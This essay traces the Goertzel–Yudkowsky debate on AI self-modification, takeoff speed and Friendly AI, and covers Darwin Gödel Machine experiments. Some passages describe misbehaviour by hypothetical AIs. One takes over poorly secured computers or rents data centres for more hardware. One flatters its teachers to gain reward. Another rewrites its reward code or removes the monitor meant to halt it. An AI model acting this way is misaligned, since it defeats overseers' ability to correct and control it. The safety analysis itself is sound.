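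Szegedy was right about the mathematics. In his paper the following month, Goertzel offered a conjecture about self-modification but wrote that he had made no serious effort to prove it. But efficiency can decide whether a project succeeds. Goertzel thought that AI would be easy with nearly unlimited computing power, so for him almost the whole problem was one of efficiency. He also didn't need a lower bound to choose between schemas and C++. He could time both, even if neither he nor Szegedy could prove that a faster schema system was impossible.

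Nine years later Goertzel came close to Szegedy's position. He compared two systems that use the same ten thinking processes. In the first, programmers have built the processes into the architecture. In the second, the architecture is a simple operating system for such processes, and the programmers have loaded the ten as content. Improving one of the processes would count as self-programming in the first system and as mere learning in the second, although both systems would have changed in the same way. He also saw no fundamental difference between an AI that improves its reasoning by editing C++ and one that does so by editing a schema.

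He therefore made self-programming a matter of degree. For any feature of a system over some period,

degree of self-programming = amount of learning about the feature × the feature's intelligence-criticality,

where a feature is intelligence-critical to the extent that changes in it help to predict changes in the system's intelligence. Suppose that a system learns a user's new address. It might score 0.9 for learning but only 0.01 for criticality, a product of 0.009. If it learns a slightly better rule for choosing its next inference, with scores of 0.3 and 0.8, the product is 0.24. Goertzel suggested how one might define both quantities, but the definitions require a measure of general intelligence, and he said that the one he used was not a practical IQ test.

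On this view, self-modification grows as a system learns about things that matter more to its intelligence, so it has no single starting date. The 2002 disagreement then narrows to whether an AI of low general intelligence could redesign the parts of itself that matter most, or whether people would first have to supply a good design and much of its knowledge.

### Whether people could write the program at all

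Both pathways required people to write a large part of a mind by hand, which Leitl thought too complex a job for any person or team. Atkins answered that people can divide a system into parts. If the parts and the connections between them are each simple enough for somebody to understand, the whole can be more complex than anyone could build in one piece. This depends on a good architect who sees how the parts will interact. Atkins's answer is right in general, since people build operating systems and aircraft this way. But it assumes that a mind divides into parts with simple connections. Goertzel's experience with the AI Engine suggested otherwise, because a change to one part could spoil another.

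Goertzel had compared goal-directed self-modification to vision or mathematical reasoning, which he saw as special skills that combine general intelligence with their own rules of thumb. Leitl asked whether this meant writing down the knowledge of human experts, and why that should work better for Goertzel than it had for Lenat. After Eurisko, Lenat had started Cyc, a project to encode common sense by hand in formal logic.

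Extropians had already argued about what Lenat's career showed. In 1998 a critic told Yudkowsky that Lenat himself had concluded from Eurisko that people had found most of the big ideas, and that progress now depended on collecting many small pieces of knowledge. Yudkowsky replied that Lenat was wrong. He wrote that Lenat had succeeded with one big insight and then failed with many small ones, since Cyc had failed all its major goals. But we would also expect Cyc to fail if an AI does need all that knowledge and people cannot enter it by hand.

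Atkins conceded that even human experts had few general methods for improving software. They could optimize small pieces and follow some rules of thumb, but good designers also relied on something like artistic judgement. She still thought that most software could become ten times better, and not only in speed, without much special knowledge. People leave it alone because a change might break something, and it is hard to prove that nothing has broken. This room for improvement favours Yudkowsky's early start, since it suggests that a program of modest ability could find plenty to improve. But the program could also break something, and if it damaged its own ability to make changes, it might not be able to repair itself.

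Leitl expected success to come from evolutionary methods and enormous amounts of computing. In May 2000 he wrote that evolutionary methods produce solutions that are hard to understand but typically much better than a programmer's. He cited evolved circuits on reconfigurable chips that were far more compact than a human designer's, though he admitted that the method did not yet work for very complex tasks. A year later he predicted that the seed of a superintelligence would be a number-crunching project that needed an impressive amount of hardware, even by the standards of machines a decade away. He wrote that thinking well enough to rewrite oneself takes more computing than chess or theorem proving.

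### What language models learned first

The most capable general programs of the 2020s are language models, which are networks containing billions of numbers called weights. A training program gradually adjusts the weights until the network becomes good at predicting the next piece of a text. People wrote most of the texts, which include books, web pages, conversations and a lot of source code. Developers began using the models to help build later ones only after this training.

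This sequence mostly supports Goertzel. The models learned to program largely from other people's code, as he said an AI would, and they could write fluent English some years before they could reliably repair a large program. They also picked up ways of reasoning that few of their training texts state as rules. Yudkowsky had predicted that nothing would happen unless the designers knew in advance how this would work, but the models learned these ways of reasoning without their developers knowing in any detail how they would do it.

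But Goertzel had imagined an infant like Baby Webmind, learning in a small world it shared with its teachers. Language models got most of their knowledge from a fixed collection of text, before anyone talked to them. They also learned English and programming at the same time, which neither man had predicted.

Yudkowsky's arguments about code explain what happened next. Because a computer can run a program and test the result, developers can give a model many programming problems and reinforce whatever led to correct answers. The quick experiments he described have helped make models strong programmers. In his account, however, the AI would do these experiments before it understood much language, while the models first learned from a vast amount of human writing.

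Both men expected programmers to write the mind as code that the AI could later read, but language models are not built that way. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that Flare, his planned programming language, would let the AI examine and tinker with its own source. A language model's source code mainly describes how to multiply and add the weights. People can read that code, but the model's knowledge is in the weights, which neither people nor the model can read as a programmer reads a line of Java.

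A reader made a similar objection to *Hard Takeoff*, a later essay in which Yudkowsky argued that an AI must understand the theory of AI, not just be able to rewrite its source. The reader complained that Yudkowsky still seemed to think an AI would be mostly "written in the code", the mistake he disliked in Cyc.

Training isn't self-modification in the 2002 sense either. Like the temperature forecaster's tuning routine, but on a huge scale, it changes the weights by a fixed procedure, and the model does not choose the changes. According to *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), automatic improvement long meant finding better weights, while people mostly kept the architecture, data, training goal and code fixed. Researchers have only recently tried to let AI improve those too.

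Leitl's forecast looks better than either pathway here. People did not write large models explicitly, the models are opaque, and producing them took an extraordinary amount of computing. He was wrong about some of the details. He expected evolution, but these models are trained by small, calculated adjustments. He also expected the work to be "embarrassingly parallel", meaning that it divides into pieces that computers can do separately, but the processors that train a large model have to exchange results constantly.

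Lenat's lesson also looks more plausible than it did in 1998. The models needed an immense number of small facts, as he thought, but they learned them from text rather than having people type them in as logic.

### Programs that edit themselves

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which rewrites its own code whenever it can prove the change will help it achieve its goals. Researchers returned to the idea once language models could program. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that nobody had found a feasible version until the arrival of powerful language-model agents, programs that let a model take actions such as running code. If this is right, practical self-modification of this kind first required something close to general intelligence.

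Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, gave up the requirement of proof, because nobody can prove that most changes to an AI are beneficial. A new tool may help one model and confuse another. Their system tries out each change instead. It starts with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and a Python program that tells the model what to do and gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The system then repeats these steps:

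1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Every agent keeps some chance of selection.
2. The parent examines the records of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into a copy of its own program, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming problems, at first on only ten and then on more if it does well.
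5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

The archive deals with the breakage that worried Atkins, since a bad change ruins only one copy. It also lets the system return to an agent that did not score well at first but turned out to be a good starting point.

After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of repairs to real Python projects, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The agents had given themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long texts and a procedure for reviewing their own work. SWE-bench problems were probably in the models' training data. That cannot by itself explain the rise, because the first and last agents used the same model, but a better agent may also be better at retrieving solutions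 the model has memorized. The improvements carried over to other models and tests, so they were not specific to one set of problems.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which the original agent made every change, so the agents improved but the one making the changes did not. The full system did better than this version, and better than one without the archive, in which each agent could build only on the latest one. The first result suggests that becoming a better programmer made an agent better at improving its own program, which is the feedback Yudkowsky had described.

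The link is looser on Polyglot, where one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the changes and another, o3-mini, took the tests. A higher score showed that the new program helped o3-mini solve exercises, but was only indirect evidence that Claude would make better changes with that program.

In both experiments, the agents could not alter the language model's weights, the tests, or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents might one day rewrite the programs that train their models, but left this for later because of the cost. The agents were therefore like the human brain as Goertzel described it in 2002, which can learn new methods while its neurons stay the same.

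Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improved programs that people gave it rather than its own. Gemini language models proposed changes, and an automatic test scored each new version. It found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known before. It also made one component of the software for training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. So a model helped to build its successor, but people chose the problems and wrote the tests, and the models' weights did not change during the search.

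The companies that train these models also use them for everyday programming. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. This is Google's own figure, and it covers all kinds of software. It is weak evidence of self-modification, because a model can write routine code without deciding anything about the design of the next model.

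Language models also changed the search for better programs. In the genetic programming of Goertzel's day, most random changes to a program were useless or harmful, and he hoped that inference would reject the bad ones. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes a method called Evolution through Large Models, in which a language model proposes the changes. The model is trained on many human-written programs, so it tends to propose changes that a programmer might make. This is close to the search through sensible changes that Goertzel wanted, but it relies on human examples instead of a reasoning system written by his team.

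Later systems have made more of the process editable, or changed how it chooses parents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its descendants as well as by its own score. If one agent solves 50 per cent of the problems but its descendants average 45, while another solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55, the second is the better parent. This corrects the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that the agent that programs best will also improve itself best. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing exactly how good a parent each agent is would be enough to imitate Schmidhuber's machine. In practice, a system can only estimate this from the descendants each agent has produced so far.

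*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a software problem, without waiting for a separate round of testing. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a system that combines the part that does the tasks and the part that makes the changes in one program, and can rewrite both. In the forecasting example near the start of this account, such a system would edit whatever came up with the doubling step. It keeps the archive and exploration of the Darwin Gödel Machine, but can work on tasks other than programming.

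All these systems get most of their general ability from models that people had already trained, which favours Goertzel's order. They also show that Yudkowsky was right on a narrower point, because an agent that solved only a fifth of its test problems could usefully modify itself, provided it had a clear measure of success.

### What would settle it

The answer depends partly on whether today's language models count as general AI. If they do, self-modification came second, because people trained them on human language and code before the models did much to improve themselves. If they don't, Yudkowsky could still be right about the first AI that does.

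An experiment could test this by extending the comparison that Zhang and colleagues made. Researchers would start with a system that can write simple programs but has learned little else from people, and run three versions with the same computing power. In the first, each new system would design its successor, including how that successor learns. In the second, the original system would design every successor. The third would learn from human texts and teachers without modifying itself. The researchers would test all three on subjects that none had practised, such as an unfamiliar game or a conversation about a neighbour's quarrel.

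Yudkowsky's order would have worked if the system that redesigns its own designer were the only one to become generally intelligent. Goertzel would have been right to put teaching first if the taught version became general while the two self-modifying versions improved only at programming. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not show which of the two was right, because its agents ran on a model that had learned from human texts before the first round.

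## How long from first self-improvement to superhuman intelligence?

In June 2002 Goertzel suggested to Yudkowsky that the gap between human-level and vastly superhuman intelligence would be smaller on Yudkowsky's route than on his own, and Yudkowsky agreed. Goertzel had guessed that crossing the gap would take a few years, while Yudkowsky's 1998 estimate for the time from a transhuman AI to the Singularity was between an hour and a year. No such AI existed to measure, so both estimates rested on assumptions about how fast it would think, how much more hardware it could get, and how much harder each improvement would be than the last.

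### Four years or two centuries

Yudkowsky's best-known illustration of a fast rise is about speed. He was already quoting his essay *Staring into the Singularity* to the Extropians in December 1996. In the opening, which Papworth (2005) reproduces in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, Yudkowsky asks what happens to the regular doubling of computing speed once AIs do the research. In a longer passage, which Hanson quoted in the 1998 posts by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky expects computers to match the human brain around 2035.

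Once AIs do the research that speeds up the computers they run on, each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so in theory the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ray Solomonoff had published a similar argument in 1985.

The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose that each doubling instead takes *r* times as much work as the one before. The researchers also work twice as fast each time, so each interval is *r*/2 times as long as the last. Ten doublings, which make the computers about a thousand times faster, then take:

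| Work for each doubling, compared with the last (*r*) | First three intervals, in years | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 2, 1, 0.5 | About 4 years |
| Half as much again (1.5) | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | About 7.5 years |
| Twice as much (2) | 2, 2, 2 | 20 years |
| Three times as much (3) | 2, 3, 4.5 | About 227 years |

If *r* is below 2, the intervals shrink and infinitely many doublings fit into 4/(2 − *r*) years. If *r* is exactly 2, the AIs' extra speed just offsets the extra difficulty, and growth stays exponential, as Kurzweil expected. If *r* is above 2, progress slows even though the AIs keep getting faster.

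The explosion Yudkowsky described needs *r* to stay below 2 until the AI is far beyond human level. Hanson in effect doubted that it would. In his example, an engineer finds each 1 per cent gain in intelligence 2 per cent harder than the last. The work needed to double intelligence then grows fourfold with each doubling, so *r* is 4.

Goertzel's estimate of a few years is compatible with a low *r*, because the total also depends on how long the first doubling takes. If the first doubling takes a day instead of two years, ten doublings take two days when *r* is 1, ten days when it is 2, and less than four months when it is 3. Goertzel and Yudkowsky could therefore have agreed about difficulty and still disagreed about whether the rise would take days or years. An AI cannot finish its first round in a day if it has to talk and work with people for weeks to test whether its new version is better.

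Some delays also do not shrink when the researchers speed up. Suppose the factory needs six months to make the new chips in each round, and the AIs' thinking takes the other eighteen months of the first round. Even if *r* is 1, ten doublings now take eight years instead of four, and no later round can take less than six months. More's objection was partly about such delays, since he expected an AI to have to wait for experiments and for slower minds. The objection applies less to software, which an AI can change without a factory.

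The history of computing could in principle show what *r* has been. If chips keep doubling in speed every two years while the work that goes into each generation grows by some factor, that factor is *r*. If engineers and their tools do twice as much work for each new generation as for the last, and it still takes two years, *r* is 2, and replacing the engineers with AIs would not cause an explosion. If they do only 20 per cent more, *r* is 1.2, and replacing them would cause one. A steady Moore's law is consistent with either value of *r*.

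In 1998 Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky's argument could mean progress depends on all the computing done by humanity, or only on the part used to design computers. He doubted both versions. He suggested that putting many more people to work on computers in 1700 would not have helped much. To assess the second version, he needed to know how many people did hardware research. He asked whether anyone had figures, but nobody supplied them in the selected posts.

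Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example as a "least-case argument". He thought most people would accept that a million years of further progress could make the world incomprehensible to us. An AI that thinks a million times faster than people would do a million years of thinking in one year. He argued that anyone who expects a strange future to arrive slowly is assuming that humans will go on setting the pace. This is a good reason not to take the human pace for granted, but faster thinking would not speed up experiments by the same factor.

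### Ten times the computing power

A faster computer lets an AI do more thinking, but the AI may need much more thinking to become only slightly more intelligent. Finney argued both sides of this question within a week. On 7 September 1998 he suggested that if computers had rules of thumb as good as people's, and their total power grew to thousands and then billions of times humanity's, their problem-solving ability might plausibly grow by a similar factor. He thought new ideas might then leave laboratories far faster than society could absorb them.

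Four days later, in a reply to Yudkowsky, Finney considered whether intelligence might be just a search through possible solutions, which more intelligent people carry out more efficiently. If so, machines might pass human genius but soon reach a level where search problems "explode exponentially" and ten times the computing power would bring only a modest improvement.

Chess illustrates his point. A player in the middle of a game has about thirty legal moves, so a program that examines every possibility needs thirty times as much computing to look one move further ahead. A computer ten times faster can't look even one move further, and a computer a thousand times faster can look only two moves further. If designing better minds is like this, each equal step in intelligence takes many times more computing than the last, and an AI that has taken one step is still far too slow to take the next.

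Yudkowsky had already listed a basic upper limit among the things that might keep a superintelligence from transforming the world. He answered that quantum computers should, at least in theory, be able to handle exponential search problems. This was too hopeful, because the general quantum search method discovered two years earlier reduces the number of steps only to about its square root. A quantum computer could search all ten-letter passwords in roughly the number of steps an ordinary one needs for all five-letter passwords, but each further letter would multiply the steps by about five, so the growth remains exponential.

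Yudkowsky's better answer was that an intelligent mind does not search everything. In *Singularity Analysis*, he compared six billion people who know a trillion words with an AI that has heard only a hundred but has formed the concept of a letter. The AI has understood something that applies to every word. In 2008 he made a similar point about chess. Human players' ratings rise roughly linearly with study time, while a program that searches the raw tree of moves needs exponentially more computing for the same gains. He attributed the difference to Kasparov searching the regularities he had learned instead of individual moves, as Deep Blue did.

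Finding better concepts is thus a way around Finney's limit, though it may not work indefinitely. From the 1980s onwards, the ratings of the best chess programs rose almost linearly for more than thirty years, while both computers and chess algorithms improved exponentially. This improvement looks slow when measured in rating points, which seems to support Finney, but fast when measured in the odds of winning. A player rated 100 points higher can expect to score 64 per cent against the other, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in ratings is exponential growth in the odds.

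Finney had noticed the same difficulty with intelligence. He asked what each new machine would be better at than the machine that designed it. He thought IQ tests would work at first, but that the machines would eventually be too intelligent for them. A machine might try to design a successor that can solve in a day what takes the designer a week, but Finney thought more intelligent people also understand things that others cannot grasp at any speed. He also worried that the machines might become very good at designing machines but little else.

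Yudkowsky gave much the same answer that he later gave O'Regan. He said that a seed AI redesigns itself one part at a time and can test each part separately, for instance by checking whether a new chess module can beat Deep Blue. The measure of the whole AI is how well it redesigns the parts. He expected early AIs to become extreme specialists in programming, but thought they could backtrack if this led to a dead end.

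With these measures, the AI can tell whether a part has improved, but not how much the whole has gained. If memory retrieval takes up 5 per cent of the AI's thinking time, making retrieval ten times faster speeds up the whole AI by less than 5 per cent. Many such improvements could add up to a small gain, and the remaining parts might be the ones nobody knows how to measure. In 1996, Yudkowsky defined "smartness" by what a mind finds obvious, what it can invent and what it can comprehend, none of which has a unit of measurement. Twirlip, another member of the list, objected that the curve could not simply be extended upwards, since it might level off at some universal point. Without a scale, neither of them could say where that point would be.

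### Where the extra hardware comes from

Yudkowsky expected most of the early gains to come from software because hardware takes longer to change. In *Singularity Analysis* he assumed that an AI's computing power would at first be constant, or at least capped, even if the cap was the whole Internet. Computing power would grow after months of ordinary progress in the computer industry, and grow sharply only when the AI could improve circuits or help build nanotechnology. An AI that got stuck before then could still search ten times as widely at a tenth of the speed, but this might not help if it was stuck because it did not understand its own architecture.

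The length of each round was also why Yudkowsky preferred AI to improving the human brain. On 12 September 1998 he wrote that brain enhancement has a two-stage cycle, in which technology improves people, who then improve the technology. An AI improves itself directly, in one stage. The brain surgery he had in mind would take years and have to begin in infancy to be fully effective. If each generation needed twenty years to grow up, ten rounds would take two centuries, even if the work never got harder.

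By 2008 Yudkowsky thought that an AI might also get a great deal of hardware at once. He imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs another fifty years to make its planned improvements. It takes over poorly secured computers on the Internet, or earns enough money to rent them, and now has 10,000 times as much computing power. He allowed that it might improve only ten times faster, conceding much of Finney's point, but the fifty years would still shrink to five. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system and so have a greater effect. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the reaction sustains itself.

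The essay *Why AI may not foom* makes the opposing case, for smooth growth that is exponential or slower. On this view, an AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers combined would progress at the rate they do, and so take decades to double its intelligence. But the essay also treats a sudden gain in hardware as a serious risk, because an AI that quickly dominated many industries or broke into many computers would probably use the extra computing power to make itself superintelligent.

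Both accounts assume that the AI could use the extra computers effectively. Slow connections were already an obstacle to Goertzel's plan for Webworld, because home computers in 2001 could not communicate fast enough for judging new schemas. Slow connections also make it hard to train large language models, whose processors must constantly exchange results. An AI would gain far more from renting a data centre with fast connections than from taking over the same number of scattered machines, but people could more easily notice and refuse the rental.

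### Hall: a community of machines

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, treated speed and the ability to learn as separate questions. He used "universality" for a level of learning ability at which a mind can keep improving itself without limit. He argued that chimpanzees lack it because they would never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they worked. If people lack it too, a human-level AI would reach the same limit as people, and a faster computer would only get it there sooner.

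Hall thought speed mattered. He expected computers of a given price to become a thousand times faster in ten years. A human-level AI that never improved its own software could then read a book in one second, take a college course in ten minutes, and do a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks.

Hall concluded that universality is possible because the scientific community seems to have it. Any learner has to favour some kinds of explanation over others, and a single scientist who favours the wrong ones can get stuck for life. A community contains people with different habits of thought, so eventually someone's will suit the problem. Hall also suggested that the average person might fall just short of universality, since research scientists have an IQ of about 140. He asked whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 might only get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 or 200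 might improve itself exponentially. He admitted that IQ tests do not measure the ability to innovate.

He therefore expected a slower takeoff than Vinge or Bostrom feared. A community of AIs would first have to reach the level of research scientists. In 2007 he estimated that only the ten or so most powerful supercomputers could run a human-level AI, and only one each. People also need years to grow up and about another decade to become experts.

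These are mostly reasons why the takeoff would start late. At the rate of progress Hall assumed, the price of one such supercomputer would buy enough computing power for a thousand human-level AIs ten years later. People could train one AI and copy it, so each would not need its own decade of training. Hall's argument gives no reason for progress to stay slow once the community exists. He also thought that early programs would be inefficient, but this gives a self-improving AI more to gain from optimizing its code, as Yudkowsky had pointed out in 1998.

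Hall predicted that "early human-level AIs will be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", but language models became good at programming early. This removed one of the delays he had counted on.

### What counts as evidence

Hanson wanted to judge the speed of a takeoff by comparing it with something that had already happened. On 17 September 1998 he asked Yudkowsky which other processes he would accept as relevant, and suggested several, including the evolution of life, economic growth, the growth of cities, human and animal learning, scientific progress and computer hardware.

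Yudkowsky answered the same day, "None, of course". He believed the outcome would depend on specific facts about minds and technology. He also rejected the comparisons that favoured his own view, and called the argument from Moore's law specious unless it came from a researcher who could say exactly how to reach the next level. He hypothesised that transhuman intelligence would move very quickly from about five times human intelligence to nanotechnology and billions of times human intelligence. But he admitted that he could use his theory to disprove other people's claims and not yet to prove his own.

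Yudkowsky had a point, since every process on the list ran without a mind that could redesign itself. But if no past case counts and nobody has built the AI, the hypothesis's numbers have no data behind them. "Five times" and "billions of times" human intelligence are not measurements on any scale, and estimates of an hour or a year are only as reliable as their assumptions.

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it again in 2008, at much greater length; the collected debate runs to more than fifty chapters. By then Yudkowsky was more willing to learn from past cases, if only to explain why a self-improving AI would differ from them. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998. He could not give an exact answer, but he thought it very wrong to expect chip progress to fall back to its 1998 level. He thought it equally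 wrong to expect that computers from 2018, sealed so that the engineers could not copy them, would make chips double every 1.8 months.

If so, the pace depended mostly on the engineers' thinking, and their brains were no faster than before. Yudkowsky therefore did not expect Moore's law to stay the same once AIs did the engineering. In 1998 Sullivan had similarly proposed comparing the thought an Intel engineer puts into a chip with the power of the chips the engineer uses.

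Yudkowsky's example doesn't quite settle this. If much better computers would hardly help the engineers, the slow part might be their thinking, or it might be testing and manufacturing, which would also slow AI engineers. An experiment with faster engineers would show which it was, but nobody could do one in 2008.

Yudkowsky also argued that a moderate pace was unlikely. He compared an AI that puts its gains back into improving itself to an investment that earns compound interest. The process, he reasoned, should either die out because improvements stop leading to more improvements, or grow very fast. A gentle rise over years or decades would require diminishing returns of just the right strength, which he compared to passing through a keyhole.

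The keyhole is wider than it sounds. In the doubling example, growth is exactly exponential only when *r* is 2, but ten doublings take 13 years if *r* is 1.8 and 32 years if it is 2.2. Both would look gradual to people living through them, although the first process would eventually explode and the second would slow down. If the first doubling took only a week, all ten would be over within four months in either case. The keyhole argument therefore needs an estimate of how long the first doubling takes, which Yudkowsky did not have.

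One reader asked Yudkowsky how he could rule out a six-month rise if he could not predict a takeoff's course numerically. He replied that these were different problems. People may be unable to say exactly where an asteroid will go, yet be able to estimate how small a region it would have to pass through to hit the Earth. But such an estimate still requires some idea of how the possible paths are distributed. The same reader pointed out that people would do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that it would depend on the human economy for some time after that, which would tie at least the first part of the rise to a human timescale.

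Hanson's alternative was still fast by ordinary standards. In 1998 he had also modelled an economy in which computers could do skilled work by running copies of scanned human brains, and found that it might double in size every few months. If it doubled every three months, it would be about a thousand times larger in two and a half years, even if no copy were more intelligent than a person. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed more about whether one improving AI could leave everyone else behind than about whether the world could change within a few years.

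Yudkowsky returned to the missing numbers in 2013, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The paper is about the returns on what he called cognitive reinvestment, in which an AI uses its intelligence to get better software or more hardware. The returns are how much additional intelligence it gets back, which affects how much it can then reinvest. According to *New report*, his announcement of the paper, he proposed writing down exact models of how an intelligence explosion might work and stating what each implies about the past, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

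This was a considerable change from 1998, when he accepted no past process as a guide, and it brought him closer to what Hanson had asked for. But he gave a reason to be careful with such models. A mind more intelligent than people would deliberately look for gaps and mistakes in human knowledge, so it would be more likely than an ordinary process to do something the models left out. The warning is reasonable, but it makes it hard to count surprises in a model's predictions as evidence against a fast takeoff.

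### AI research with AI researchers

While people still do most of the research, even a very fast AI speeds it up only a little. If an AI did a quarter of a laboratory's work instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, the research would go only a third faster. The AI would have to do half the work to double the pace, and 90 per cent of it to make the research ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration comes near the end, when little human work remains. We would therefore expect a modest effect at first whether or not a fast takeoff follows.

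Such an effect would still count against the idea that self-improvement runs away as soon as an AI starts to contribute, a possibility Yudkowsky had allowed for only as a safety precaution. The AI's share of the work would also be hard to interpret, because an AI can do research without making it faster. A researcher who only checks the AI's results may save a great deal of time, or may spend as long checking as the work used to take.

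To distinguish these views, researchers would need to measure how the time taken for each equal improvement changes as AI does more of the work. A laboratory could run the experiment Yudkowsky imagined for Intel. It would give similar teams, equal in size and computing resources, successive generations of a model as their research assistant. Each team would try to halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance, then halve it again in the next round.

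If the better assistants made each halving take less time than the last, Yudkowsky's feedback would be outpacing the growing difficulty. Roughly constant intervals would favour Kurzweil's steady growth, and lengthening intervals would favour Hanson's diminishing returns. The laboratory would have to record separately how long the teams spent thinking, how long they waited for training runs, and how much of the work people still did. Otherwise, a long interval might only reflect time spent waiting for the computers. The laboratory would also have to test the new models on research itself, because a model that reaches the same score with less computing may be no better at finding the next improvement.

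## What must be safe before self-improvement begins?

The speed of a takeoff also determines how much safety work people can put off. Suppose a team needs six weeks to notice and correct a bad goal its AI has acquired. If the AI takes a year to produce each new version of itself, the team can fix the goal before the next version appears, but if it takes a day, it will have produced about forty more versions by then, any of which may have made the fault worse. Yudkowsky planned for the faster pace, so he wanted the AI's goals in order before it could redesign itself in earnest. Goertzel expected a pace closer to the slower one, and planned to teach the AI good values and keep adjusting them as it matured.

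### Friendliness before machine code

Yudkowsky explained his approach in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which he released seven weeks before the milestones post. A Friendly AI had to stay benevolent long after it passed human intelligence, so he rejected safeguards that work only while the AI is weak or misinformed. For example, programmers might keep an AI off the Internet by letting it believe that no such network exists, but this would fail as soon as the AI learned the truth. He also advised developers to assume that they could not restrain an AI by force, so their safety would depend on what the AI wanted.

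Since nobody can write down the right action for every situation, the AI would have to work out many of them itself. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two political parties fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents but disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly AI in charge of traffic would use whichever side was actually safer. Ideally, he wrote, an AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were mistaken about what that was.

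In the milestones post, Yudkowsky distinguished the structure of Friendliness from its content. The content is what the AI knows about treating people well, for example that people do not like to lose their homes. The structure is the machinery that lets the AI learn such things and correct its mistakes about them. Yudkowsky thought that programmers could complete the structure even while the AI's whole world was a few billiard balls and it could know very little about people.

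He also said the structure had to be complete before the AI wrote its own machine code or became significantly creative in modelling itself, whichever came first. Preferably it would be ready much sooner, before the programmers had finished the structure of the AI's general intelligence. He did not say why he chose these two events, but after either one the AI could change itself in ways its programmers had not foreseen. He set the deadline early because, for safety, he assumed a takeoff might begin while the AI was still modifying itself blindly.

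If the takeoff comes late, a project loses some time by meeting such a deadline. The greater difficulty is that the programmers must design a goal system for a mind they have never seen running.

### Controlled ascent

Yudkowsky wanted developers to finish all Friendliness work before a takeoff began. If they had not, he insisted on at least a "controlled ascent subgoal", and a "controlled ascent programmatic feature" where applicable. He also wanted the AI to have the complete structure for deliberating about Friendliness, if at all possible.

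He did not define a controlled ascent in the post, but the name suggests that the AI deliberately holds back its own improvement. If an AI with this subgoal found itself improving faster than its programmers could follow, it would stop, tell them, and wait while they finished their work on its goals. A programmatic feature would be ordinary code that did not need the AI's agreement, such as a monitor that halts the AI when its test scores rise too quickly.

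A subgoal is a goal that serves another goal, so the AI would hold back for the sake of Friendliness. It would reason that its idea of Friendliness may still contain mistakes, that these will do more harm once the AI is powerful, and that people can help find them now. This is demanding, because the AI has to recognise that a takeoff has begun, doubt its own goals, and temporarily give up abilities that would help it pursue them. But it does not have to know much about people, which may be why Yudkowsky thought that programmers could give it a real subgoal of this kind in the first of his three stages.

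An AI that is blindly tuning its heuristics could start becoming more intelligent before it understands what a takeoff is, in which case the subgoal would not help. A monitor might catch this if there were a good measure of the AI's intelligence. However, an AI that can rewrite its whole program can also remove the monitor, so its programmers would eventually have to rely on the subgoal.

### An upbringing instead of a deadline

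Goertzel called *Creating Friendly AI* "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". Yet in his own design, good values were part of the AI's education. Baby Webmind tried to increase a quantity called happiness, which its teachers were to redefine by hand as the system matured.

The advantage is that the first definition does not have to be right. Suppose an AI gains happiness whenever its teachers are pleased, and so learns to flatter them. The teachers can notice this and change the definition, perhaps to give more weight to telling them things that turn out to be true.

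The teachers can correct the AI only while they control how its happiness is defined. Once the AI rewrites its own source code, as Goertzel planned, it can also change the part that calculates its happiness. From then on, the teachers could correct it only if it wanted them to, and Yudkowsky intended his structure to ensure roughly this willingness. Goertzel's pathway therefore needs some of the same safeguards, but its four steps don't include a point by which they must be ready.

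In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) described the upbringing in more detail. ("Transcension" was his word for a fundamental change in the nature of life and mind, whether fast or slow.) Teachers would set the AI a good example and scold it when it behaved badly. Unlike parents, they would also spend much of their time studying and modifying the inside of its "brain". He thought they would have to teach a specific ethical system, because a baby mind cannot learn from abstract principles alone.

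Goertzel also wanted to build values into the way the AI thinks. For example, the part of Novamente that invents concepts could be rewarded for concepts that contain a lot of new pattern, or that tend to make the system happy when it thinks about them. He expected values spread throughout the system to be more natural to it than rules at the top.

### Would the values survive?

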